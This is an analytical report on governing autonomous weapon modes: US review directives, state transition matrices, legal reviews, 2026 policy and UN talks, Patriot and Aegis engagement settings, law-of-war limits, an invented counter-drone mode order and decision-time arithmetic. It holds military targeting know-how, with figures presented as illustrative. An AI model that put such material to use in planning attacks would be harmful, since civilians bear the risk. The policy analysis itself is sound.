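The directive requires a new review when algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. If the officials approved the search mode for attacking tanks in open country, using it against trucks in towns seems clearly to require a new review, even if the code is identical. A recognition model that engineers retrain every month is harder to judge, since each version may differ only slightly from the last but a great deal from the one the officials approved. Comparing every new version with the approved one would reveal this gradual change.

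The second example is a gun that protects an air base from rockets and drones. On its automatic setting, it fires at incoming objects unless the operator stops it. It has an autonomous mode and has never had a senior review, so the first answer is no. The second answer is yes, provided the operator can stop the gun before it does unacceptable damage. The gun doesn't have to be on the base, because the exemption covers networked defence from elsewhere.

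The gun can lose its exemption without any change to its hardware. If the army moves it forward and lets it choose ground vehicles to attack, the gun is no longer defending the base. It is no longer effectively operator-supervised if the crew leaves it on overnight with nobody at the console. Both uses would need senior approval first.

### Operating states and the transition matrix

The directive has rules for retesting weapons that engineers change after the first operational tests. These rules refer to a system's "operating state", which is a variable or set of variables that reflects its status, and its "state transition matrix", which describes its ability to move from one operating state to another.

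The operating mode is only one part of the state. Patriot has two engagement settings and two identification settings, which give four combinations. Counting whether the battery is in contact with its headquarters doubles that to eight.

The directive has no example matrix. The one below shows the four states of an imaginary gun on an uncrewed ground vehicle. Each row is the gun's current state, each column is the state it might move to, and each cell shows who or what can make the change.

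| From / to | Safe | Remotely controlled | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | – | Operator | Not possible | Not possible |
| **Remotely controlled** | Operator | – | Operator | Not possible |
| **Semi-autonomous** | Operator, or system after a fault | Operator | – | Operator with commander's code |
| **Operator-supervised autonomous** | Operator, or system after a fault | Not possible | Operator | – |

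This gun has four states and allows eight of the 12 possible changes between them. It can't go straight from safe to autonomous fire. The operator first has to take remote control, then switch to semi-autonomous mode and enter the boundaries of the firing area. After that, the operator can enter a code from the commander and let the gun choose its own targets.

If an update allows the gun to switch itself from remote control to supervised autonomous mode when it detects an incoming drone, one cell in the second row changes from "not possible" to "system". All four states work as before, so testers who checked each state separately would find nothing wrong.

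But the gun can now start selecting targets before anyone has entered the boundaries or the code. The operator, who was just steering the vehicle, may not realise that the gun has switched to supervised autonomous mode. Returning to remote control is also harder than it should be, because the matrix doesn't allow a direct switch and the operator has to go through the safe or semi-autonomous state first, while a drone approaches.

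For a new or revised state, the directive calls for extra tests of how the system behaves in that state. Changes to the matrix "may require whole system follow-on operational" testing. The directive doesn't explain why, but the gun illustrates a good reason. A new route between states changes what happens before the weapon enters a state, so the weapon can fail in a state that is itself unchanged. A test that begins with the gun correctly set up in supervised autonomous mode would not reveal the problem.

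A system with n states has n × (n − 1) possible changes from one state to another, so eight states give 56 and twenty give 380, not counting sequences of several changes. Testing them all in the field is expensive, which probably explains the word "may". The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how much retesting to order. A reviewer can narrow the retesting by comparing the old matrix with the new one, cell by cell. Any new route into an autonomous mode, or any lost route out of one, is a strong reason to retest the whole system.

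### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 doesn't bind it as a treaty rule. It reviews weapons under its own policies. The directive requires a legal review whenever a military department intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon is exempt from the senior review. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

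The phrase "in some or all circumstances" matters for weapons with several modes because each mode may be lawful in different circumstances. The attack drone may be lawful in general when an operator picks each vehicle, while its search mode may be lawful only in areas with no civilian traffic. A single finding for the whole drone would hide this difference, so a useful review gives a finding for each mode and lists the conditions attached to it, which commanders can then turn into limits on a mission.

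Lawyers also need test results, because they can't judge whether a search mode can tell military vehicles from civilian ones without knowing how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what weather. A preliminary review before development can catch a weapon that would be unlawful by design, but much of the legal review has to wait for the trials.

A weakness of Article 36 is that governments review their own weapons and the article does not require them to publish the results. Governments also disagree about how new texts should refer to the duty to review weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to a draft in the UN talks that introduced its measures for preventing harm as steps states would take "in addition to their legal obligations". Many of those states are already obliged to review weapons, and the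 group feared that the phrase would give these measures less weight than the rest of the text.

### American rules in 2026

By the spring of 2026, senators and Pentagon officials agreed that the directive was out of date. The administration had asked for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, more than 240 times its budget of $225 million that year. *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (Navy Times, 2026) reports that Senator Joni Ernst warned that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and would probably change more often in future.

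In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that it be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit a wider policy of adopting military AI faster. The memorandum doesn't specify any change to the senior review or its exemptions.

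It does require military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An operator-supervised mode could meet that definition even if no one approves individual shots.

The September deadline passed with no sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as NDTV reports it did when it approved its revised targeting doctrine. Before relying on the 2023 text, readers can check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer version.

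The memorandum also deals with companies that restrict how the military uses their AI. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon and Anthropic had clashed over the company's refusal to allow its Claude models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that the models were not reliable enough for such weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. The dispute went to court.

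NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. A summary accompanying Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the termination clause as largely a response to a legal battle. Under this approach, a supplier's terms of use can't reliably keep a weapon out of a particular mode, so the limit has to come from the government's own rules.

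Congress may write some of those rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would codify the senior review, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it by revising a directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and to step in or end an attack, and that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control. The weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

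The committee took substantial portions of this from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Senate version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), shows how hard it is to write manual fallback into law. It calls for manual control when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack, but only "when appropriate given system design". Some qualification is unavoidable, because a crew beside a gun can take over when its software fails, but nobody can take manual control of a distant drone whose only radio link is jammed. However, a manufacturer could design a weapon with no manual control and then argue that manual control doesn't suit the design.

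Kelly's bill would also require regular assessments of operators' ability to identify and engage targets manually, since a manual mode is of little use if the crew has forgotten how to use it. Its record-keeping rule covers operators' actions as well as the machine's data. Evidence of this kind has been missing from the argument over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya.

The committee would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against a real enemy. The administration had meanwhile proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave too few testers for stricter testing rules to have much effect.

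None of this appeared to be law by early December. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on July 22, eight days after a vote to open debate in the Senate failed. The House bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, and according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, it also requires updates to the policy on autonomous weapons. The two chambers would still have to agree on one text, which may not include the Senate committee's rules.

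Rules also depend on the people who apply them, and a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, found gaps in how officials apply the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the survey, published on October 14. GAO asked ten officials, each working on a different AI project, about six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo.

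Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

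The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Some were at an early stage, and some were tools for tasks such as processing surveillance data, so the survey doesn't measure compliance with Directive 3000.09. The answers on monitoring are still worrying. The senior review requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon reaches the troops, because changes in surroundings or data can make a weapon unreliable after it has passed its tests.

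### The dispute at the UN conference

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from November 16 to the early hours of November 21, 2026, to decide whether to negotiate one. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups.

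The largest group of states wanted binding law. RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, relaying the Guardian's reporting, puts their number at more than 100. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. A month earlier, 163 states had voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports nine abstentions and five votes against, from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

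Supporters of a treaty are mainly concerned about how little the user of an autonomous weapon knows. According to ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. That makes it hard to protect civilians and to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds that rules will be much harder to agree on once armies have built their practice around these weapons.

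The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict all others. This would go well beyond the American directive. For example, the Red Cross proposal would ban a drone mode that searches for enemy soldiers. Under the directive, such a mode can't use the exemptions for defensive weapons, which cover only materiel targets, but the senior officials could still approve it.

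Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding political agreement to a treaty. Some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was enough, in which case non-binding guidance would only need to explain how to apply it. Guidance is also quicker to revise as technology changes, and states that would reject a treaty might accept guidance. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France also tried to build support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

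Armies can neglect guidance without breaking any law. In a small example from the GAO survey, some projects failed to follow principles that came from a memo and were not formal rules. A treaty is legally binding, but only on the states that join it, and the states that refuse may be the ones with the most autonomous weapons.

The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reports that Russia opposed new restrictions because it believed humanitarian law already regulates autonomous weapons. According to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*, Russia, the United States, Israel and other states considered the demands for a treaty premature and excessive. The United States proposed a five-year timetable instead.

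Russia is right that existing law applies. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market is bound by the same rules as one who fires artillery at it. But those rules don't specify which steps of an attack a person must perform, so governments that accept the same law can still disagree about whether a search mode is acceptable. States that favour a treaty want to settle that question in advance, while states that rely on existing law want each military to decide.

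This disagreement had already affected the draft the experts prepared before the conference. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on amendments at the experts' September meeting and removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike. That requirement would have ruled out many uses of autonomous modes.

China's position is unclear. RBC-Ukraine lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to, but China had abstained in the October vote. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times calls its stance a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

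The conference ended with a compromise mandate that gives a group of governmental experts two years to draw up an instrument by consensus. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol is one of the options. Its previous mandate was only to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the verb "negotiate" in the new mandate and that the participants settled on "develop". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* gives the agreed word as "elaborate". Either word lets the experts draft treaty language without committing any state to sign a treaty. Under the consensus rule, one state could still block the result in 2028.

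## Setting the mode for a mission

Approval determines which modes a weapon may have. Someone must then choose a mode for each mission, and that choice is implemented through orders that different people write at different times. For example, other people decide much of what a Patriot system will do in automatic mode before the crew sits down at the console.

### From the rules of engagement to the console

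Two lines of authority apply at that console. According to the U.S. Army's main air-defence manual (U.S. Army, 2020), Army commanders command the unit, but officers with delegated authority control its fire under the joint force commander's directives. The officer who writes a battery's procedures may therefore have little say over when the battery can shoot.

The joint force commander, who leads all the services in a theatre, approves the rules of engagement. According to the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, that commander or an area air defence commander sets hostile criteria, such as a speed, height or heading that marks an aircraft as an enemy within a certain block of airspace. The publication also states that the highest headquarters able to manage the battle normally keeps engagement authority, though the level usually differs by type of target. For example,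 a battery might be free to fire at ballistic missiles but need an order from a higher headquarters to fire at a helicopter.

The area air defence plan also specifies a "mode of control", which, unlike an operating mode, is whether headquarters controls the fighting centrally or leaves it to lower units. The plan lists the events that should trigger a change and names who may order it. A mode order (a written instruction fixing a weapon's operating mode and its limits) can usefully do the same.

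Under the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, Patriot operators select automatic or semi-automatic engagement mode according to their unit's tactical standing operating procedures. The battalion's command post can engage targets automatically through a battery only if that battery is also in automatic mode and under centralised control. If the battery is in semi-automatic mode, the battalion's computer therefore cannot fire the battery's missiles without human action.

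Weapons control status comes down from higher headquarters, and the crew or the battalion enters it in the system. The console has switches for hold, tight and free, and the system defaults to tight if nobody presses one. The status can cover the battery's whole sector, with different statuses for particular volumes of airspace inside it. Together with the identity of each track, it determines what automatic mode may fire at:

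| Identity of the track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile | No, but the crew may fire manually | Yes | Yes |

Patriot fires at nothing by itself when it is in automatic mode with a hold order over the whole sector. If the crew then opens one "free" volume over the approach it expects enemy missiles to take, the system can choose targets only there. The Army recommended a similar arrangement for the strongest protection of friendly aircraft, with hold as the general rule and few or no exceptions. It also used hold volumes to protect refuelling areas and fighter patrols.

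Identification settings can also change which targets a system fires at, even when the mode stays the same. Patriot's identification software had three sets of point values, for peacetime, raised alert and war, and operators could change sets during operations. An aircraft flying the same path might be classified as unknown under one set and hostile under another. Under weapons tight, a hostile classification makes the aircraft eligible for automatic fire. A mode order for such a system should therefore specify the identification settings as well as the mode.

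### Battle orders and doctrine statements at sea

The captain of a US warship makes many of these choices in a document called battle orders. *Battle Orders*, an undated Navy training slide, lists the selection of equipment modes among the document's minimum contents. It also advises captains to specify in the orders how freely the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on watch, may release them. The orders can also include engagement criteria and pre-planned responses for a ship that may have to move quickly from peaceful surroundings into combat.

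Numbered weapon postures describe how ready a ship's weapons are to fire. In posture 1, crews have installed the firing devices, and the command may set the fire-control system to track and engage automatically. But according to the notes to *Weapon Posture 1*, a slide that cites a 1994 tactical note, operators must still take some action before any weapon can fire. A ship whose status board shows "auto engage" therefore won't necessarily fire by itself.

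A ship can also hold different postures for different threats. *Battle Group Operations*, a companion slide, gives a Fifth Fleet example with posture 1 for air and surface warfare and posture 2 for undersea warfare. The slides are probably decades old, so current practice may differ.

Aegis, the Navy's radar and missile system, allows finer control. Its operators store rules, called doctrine statements, in the ship's computers. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a naval training text, these rules define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions.

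Under a hypothetical statement, the system would engage any track that is not friendly, is heading for the ship, flies below 50 metres at more than 250 metres a second, and comes within 20 kilometres. If only that statement is active and an operator can stop the engagement, the ship is in operator-supervised autonomous mode against low, fast missiles and in semi-autonomous mode against everything else. Patriot's single switch can't be used to set different modes for different threats, although its volumes and identity rules achieve some of the same effect.

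The person who writes a doctrine statement decides how the system will treat anything that fits a description, often before any target exists. Whether that decision is a good one depends on what else could fit. A friendly fighter coming home low and fast with a broken transponder matches the invented statement. Testing a proposed statement against recordings of ordinary traffic would reveal some of these cases before the ship activates it. Crews would also need to test statements together, because one may cause the system to fire at a track that another was meant to leave alone.

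### Choosing a mode, factor by factor

The choice of mode depends partly on the type of target. Operator-supervised autonomous mode suits ballistic missiles, which have nobody aboard and follow a distinctive flight path. The U.S. Army has specific rules for engaging ballistic missiles immediately, while the rules for aircraft may allow more time. Semi-autonomous mode suits crewed aircraft, and also ground vehicles, since an army truck can look much like a farmer's. Remote control or semi-autonomous mode with a close view of the target suits people on foot, because whether they may be attacked can depend on what they are doing at that moment.

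Small drones complicate the choice of mode. A mistake involving an uncrewed aircraft is less serious than one involving a crewed aircraft, but drones that fly low and slowly and barely show up on radar are hard to identify.

The presence of civilians or friendly forces favours a mode in which a person selects each target. If they keep to known places, planners can draw hold volumes or no-fire areas around those places and allow more automation elsewhere. These zones don't protect a refugee column or a lost patrol, because planners don't know where to draw them.

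**Warning time.** A warning time too short for a person to check a track and fire favours operator-supervised autonomous mode. Before giving up human selection of targets, though, planners should see whether moving a radar forward or posting observers would give them more time.

**Link reliability** matters only if a person's command has to cross the link. A crew connected to its gun by cable can ignore it. A remotely controlled drone needs the link until impact, a semi-autonomous one only until the operator has selected a target, and an operator-supervised one for as long as the operator is supposed to be able to stop it.

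An unreliable link therefore favours semi-autonomous mode, with the target selected before launch or early in the flight. Jamming doesn't make a weapon any better at telling a tank from a tractor, although it is a good reason to want full autonomy and the one people often give.

A radar can track an object to within a few metres without reliably identifying it. High confidence in the object's identity favours automation, while low confidence favours leaving the decision to a person who has information the software lacks, such as a camera picture, a flight plan or a phone line to air traffic control. An operator who sees only the software's symbol for the object mostly adds delay.

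In an example from the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, an aircraft that Patriot's software has labelled hostile might then give a valid answer to a Mode 3 challenge, which uses an unencrypted code that civil aircraft also use. An operator might have to relabel the aircraft as a friend by hand. In semi-automatic mode the operator decides when to launch, but in automatic mode the operator has to make the correction before the system launches a missile.

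How long a selection stays valid depends on how soon the target could be confused with something else. Suppose an operator selects a truck two kilometres from the nearest similar one. If both can drive at 40 km/h and nobody is watching them, they could meet within 90 seconds and swap places within three minutes. If the weapon takes four minutes to arrive, the commander can keep a sensor on the truck, have an operator select it again shortly before the weapon arrives, or accept that the weapon will choose the target.

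The scattered tank formation that Just Security describes poses the same problem, with more vehicles and a longer delay. Semi-autonomous mode suits a fixed target such as a bridge even over a long flight, because the bridge won't move. But the people crossing it will have changed, so the risk to civilians needs a fresh check even if the choice of target doesn't.

These factors often conflict, most obviously when warning is short and civilians are close. It is better to first rule out the modes that are unsuitable for the target, the surroundings or the sensors, and then choose among the rest based on warning time and link reliability. If each mode were instead given a total score, urgency could outweigh a sensor's inability to tell the target from an airliner. If no mode remains, the commander needs another weapon or has to confine this one to a place where at least one mode is suitable.

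### Limits on area, time, targets and shots

Confining the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter time reduces the risk because fewer civilian objects come within its reach. If a gun on automatic would wrongly attack one in 20 of the civilian objects entering its zone, and eight enter during a shift, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 34%. If traffic is evenly spread, halving both the area and the time would reduce the number of objects to about two and the chance to about 10%.

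The calculation treats each mistake as independent. If the software consistently mistakes one model of delivery drone for an enemy type, every drone of that model is at risk, and the average error rate does not show how large that risk is. Limits on the target class address such consistent errors better, for example by excluding objects of a certain size or allowing fire only at those heading for the base.

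An area limit needs a height as well as a boundary on the ground, and it has to allow for missed shots that fly past the target. A time limit needs something to enforce it. In 1987, Patriot crews and battalions switched their volumes on and off by hand, so an end time in the order took effect only if someone acted on it. A timer can end automatic mode without anyone acting, but it may do so in the middle of an attack.

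Under current Army technique, a unit that loses all contact with other headquarters keeps the rules in force at the time and still makes any changes already scheduled. If a commander schedules "weapons free" for 6 a.m. and then cancels it, a battery that has lost contact may not hear of the cancellation and would then switch anyway.

A cap on shots does little to prevent the first mistake but limits how often the system can repeat it. A Patriot battery in 1987 could have 32 missiles ready, four on each of eight launchers. An enemy can exploit the cap by sending cheap decoys first to use up the allowed shots, so the order should specify who can renew the cap and how quickly.

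Automatic mode can waste shots. Patriot's software did not delay an automatic launch even when it predicted that hills would hide the target from the radar before impact. The Army advised operators to use their judgement and wait for a better opportunity.

Some limits apply to a single target. An "engage hold" order stops a Patriot system in automatic mode from engaging one specified track. The system stays in automatic mode for all other tracks, and missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" sounds similar but requires the unit to divert or destroy missiles in flight if it can. Mode orders should use the exact terms, because confusing them could lead to the loss of a friendly aircraft.

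### What the law of war requires

Three rules of the law of war affect the choice of mode. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the anticipated concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule on precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

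Additional Protocol I sets out the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The United States is not a party to it but accepts the first two as binding, along with a duty to take feasible precautions.

A mode is part of the method of attack, so the precautions apply to choosing it. The commander should use semi-autonomous mode if it is feasible and would achieve the same military result with less danger to civilians. Feasibility depends on the circumstances. A person may be unable to check each missile with ten seconds of warning, but ten minutes is enough time to do so. Using a gun's automatic mode could therefore be lawful during a raid but hard to justify during a quiet period, even in the same place.

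Weapons free needs particular care because it lets a system in automatic mode fire at unknown tracks. Failing to identify an aircraft as friendly does not verify that it is a military target. The status is easier to justify if the authorities have closed the airspace to civil traffic, or if almost nothing but an incoming missile would meet the criteria.

The best argument that the law leaves the mode open is that its wording sets duties for the people who plan and decide on attacks but doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can carry out those duties in advance by studying the area, limiting the weapon and predicting the harm, as commanders have long done before an artillery barrage. If software identifies incoming missiles more accurately than a tired crew does, requiring manual approval could increase the danger to civilians.

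Allied policy fits the reading that the law does not prescribe a mode. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, describes the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the British "appropriate human oversight" as different policy formulas based on the same body of law. The two countries would hardly need such flexible wording if the law prescribed a mode.

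The best argument for requiring a human decision is that a target's legal status can change after the weapon is activated. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at once. A building may lose its military value when troops leave, and civilians may move in. Proportionality requires someone to weigh the military gain against harm to civilians, using what is known at the time. A commander who switched on a search mode three hours earlier couldn't have made that comparison for a target nobody had found yet, and a target library doesn't contain the information needed for it.

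On this argument, attacks on people, on objects with civilian uses, and on anything among moving civilians require a human decision shortly before force is used. Supporters of the open reading can reply that commanders may judge the whole operation in advance and assume the worst about who might be present.

If "an attack" means the whole period in which the weapon searches, one decision at the start may cover every strike. If it means a single strike, someone has to verify and weigh each one. The reading that leaves the choice of mode open fits the wording better, since the rules never mention modes. But a judgement made in advance works only while its assumptions hold, and assumptions about people in a contested town may fail within minutes. A general permission for autonomous modes therefore doesn't make using one there lawful, and in many such cases the only feasible way to meet the duties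 is to have a human select the targets.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

American targeting doctrine now anticipates more use of autonomous modes. The April 2026 revision adds a chapter on the future of targeting and foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor. Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished text, quotes it as saying that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

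The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that using AI exclusively would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and require unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it doesn't supply. Commanders remain responsible, whatever automated tool they use, for priorities, effects and timing in their areas and for following the law of war.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Admiral Brad Cooper had written in March, in a post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* likewise distinguish AI that supports the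 steps of an attack from AI that controls them.

The official's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate if the statement describes the present and the doctrine a possible future. Cooper's "always" is harder to reconcile with a future of completely autonomous systems. Patriot in automatic mode selects and strikes targets, so the official's statement is true only if "AI technologies" excludes older rule-based software. "Critical operational decisions" could mean the decision to fire each shot, or only the decision to turn a mode on.

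A human in the loop may also have very little time for each decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System, a targeting and decision-support tool, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. This doesn't show that the decisions got worse, but promising that people will make the decisions doesn't ensure that they can make them carefully.

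The public can check only part of this because the latest public edition of the joint doctrine dates from 2018. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) confirms that the service updated its targeting doctrine on May 1 to match the joint revision, with 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm. Its short summary of the changes doesn't mention AI initiating actions.

For a commander setting a mode now, the new chapter is a forecast. It doesn't approve a weapon or delegate engagement authority, and a crew can't cite it as permission to use automatic mode.

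### An illustrative mode order

The base, weapons and figures in this example are invented. The base is overseas, in an armed conflict, and the enemy attacks it with small drones, sometimes many at once. The nearest edge of a civil air corridor is five kilometres to the east. Friendly helicopters arrive from the west along a fixed lane.

The base has two radar-guided guns that can hit drones up to two kilometres away. Their shells self-destruct at 2.5 kilometres, before reaching the corridor. The base also has interceptor missiles, whose eight-kilometre range covers the corridor. Both weapons have semi-autonomous and automatic modes, and cables connect them to the crew.

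The commander first has to check the terms of the weapons' approval. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone guidance is meant to speed up approvals. He reissued it in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The guidance allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, but doesn't change the rules on operational use. Any conditions on the guns' approval belong in the mode order, because the crew may never see the approval itself.

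The order begins with the modes and their limits:

| Subject | Illustrative order |
|---|---|
| Initial mode | Semi-autonomous for guns and interceptors; one operator selects targets and another checks for friendly and civil aircraft |
| Weapons control status | Tight in general; hold in the helicopter lane, and in the corridor plus a one-kilometre margin |
| Validity of a selection | Lapses if the radar loses the track for three seconds |
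| Automatic mode | Guns only |
| Area for automatic fire | Within two kilometres of the guns and below 300 metres, outside the hold volumes |
| Duration | Ten minutes, then back to semi-autonomous unless renewed |
| Target class | Drones identified as hostile, with wingspans under three metres, flying towards the base at less than 80 metres a second |
| Shots | Eight engagements per period, with a warning to the crew after six |

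The interceptors stay in semi-autonomous mode because a mistake with one could destroy an airliner. The guns can operate more autonomously because their shells can't reach airliners.

The order then sets out the changes:

| Change | Conditions | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Guns to automatic | More hostile drones are approaching than the crew can engage one by one; cameras work; no crewed aircraft is in or heading for the firing area | Base air defence commander, or the crew chief for one period if the commander can't be reached |
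| Renewal of time or shots | The attack continues and the other conditions still hold | Base air defence commander |
| Guns back to semi-autonomous | A limit is reached, a camera fails, or an aircraft leaves the corridor towards the base | Any operator, without asking |
| Stop all fire | Anyone sees an unsafe condition or an engagement nobody can explain | Anyone in the crew |
| Guns to automatic again after an operator has stopped it | The crew has explained and dealt with the cause | Base air defence commander |
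| Interceptors to automatic, or a change to the hold volumes | New risk assessment and a new written order | Area air defence commander |

Reducing automation is deliberately easier than increasing it. An unnecessary return to semi-autonomous mode may let a drone through, but a friendly crew could die while an operator waits for permission to switch. The U.S. Army already applies this principle to its "stop fire" order, which anyone in a fire unit can give on detecting an unsafe condition.

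Before signing the order, the commander can test it against difficult cases. Suppose a light aircraft with engine trouble leaves the corridor and glides towards the runway at 50 metres a second. It is three kilometres from the automatic firing area, so the crew has 60 seconds to switch the guns back from automatic mode. The aircraft may match the limits on height, speed and heading, so if the software has also labelled it hostile, only its wingspan keeps it out of the target class. The system measures wingspan by camera, which is why the order forbids automatic mode when a camera fails.

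The camera rule should cover fog as well as broken equipment, so the commander changes "cameras work" to "cameras can measure the target". The enemy may then choose to attack in fog, when the crew has to select every target by hand. If that leaves the base too exposed, the commander can ask for more guns or ask the aviation authorities to close the corridor during attacks. Dropping the camera rule instead would shift the risk to anyone in the light aircraft.

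A friendly drone returning with a dead transponder is harder to handle, because it could meet every criterion for the target class if the software labels it hostile. The order should route returning drones through the helicopter lane, where automatic fire is off. An enemy who notices this may send drones down the same lane. The crew can still fire at those manually in self-defence, so the base needs enough operators to watch the lane even while the guns are on automatic.

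## Switching to automatic engagement under attack

The mode order for the invented base lets the crew switch its guns to automatic when more hostile drones are approaching than the crew can engage one by one. Before an attack, a commander can estimate how many the crew can engage from the radar's range, the drones' speed and the time an operator needs for each one. If more drones than that are expected, some will get through unless the guns fire without waiting for permission.

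### The time left for a human decision

An incoming missile needs a certain time to fly from the point where the radar detects it to the last point where destroying it still helps. The defender's equipment uses up part of that time, and the crew has the rest:

decision time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ missile speed − system time

System time covers forming a steady track, launching an interceptor and flying it to the intercept point.

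In an illustrative example, a ship's radar sits 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of five metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 27.6 km away (the usual approximation for radar is 4.12 × (√20 + √5)). The ship has to destroy the missile at least 2 km away, or the wreckage may still hit. Forming a track takes six seconds and launching an interceptor takes four. The interceptor, averaging 600 metres a second, needs another 3.3 seconds to cover 2 km, so the system needs 13.3 seconds in total.

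| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 27.6 km to 2 km | 85.3 s | 28.4 s |
| System time | 13.3 s | 13.3 s |
| Left for people | 72 s | 15 s |
| Complete decisions at 8 s each | 9 | 1 |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by almost four-fifths, because the time the system needs stays the same. Above about 1,200 metres a second, less than eight seconds remain, so the operator can't finish even one decision.

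Real crews have reported times in this range. The destroyer USS Carney spent months shooting down weapons fired over the Red Sea by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Its captain said that responding to an anti-ship ballistic missile took nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to establish that the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was on deck. An American general quoted in The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* said the Patriot crew that defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025 expected to have about two minutes.

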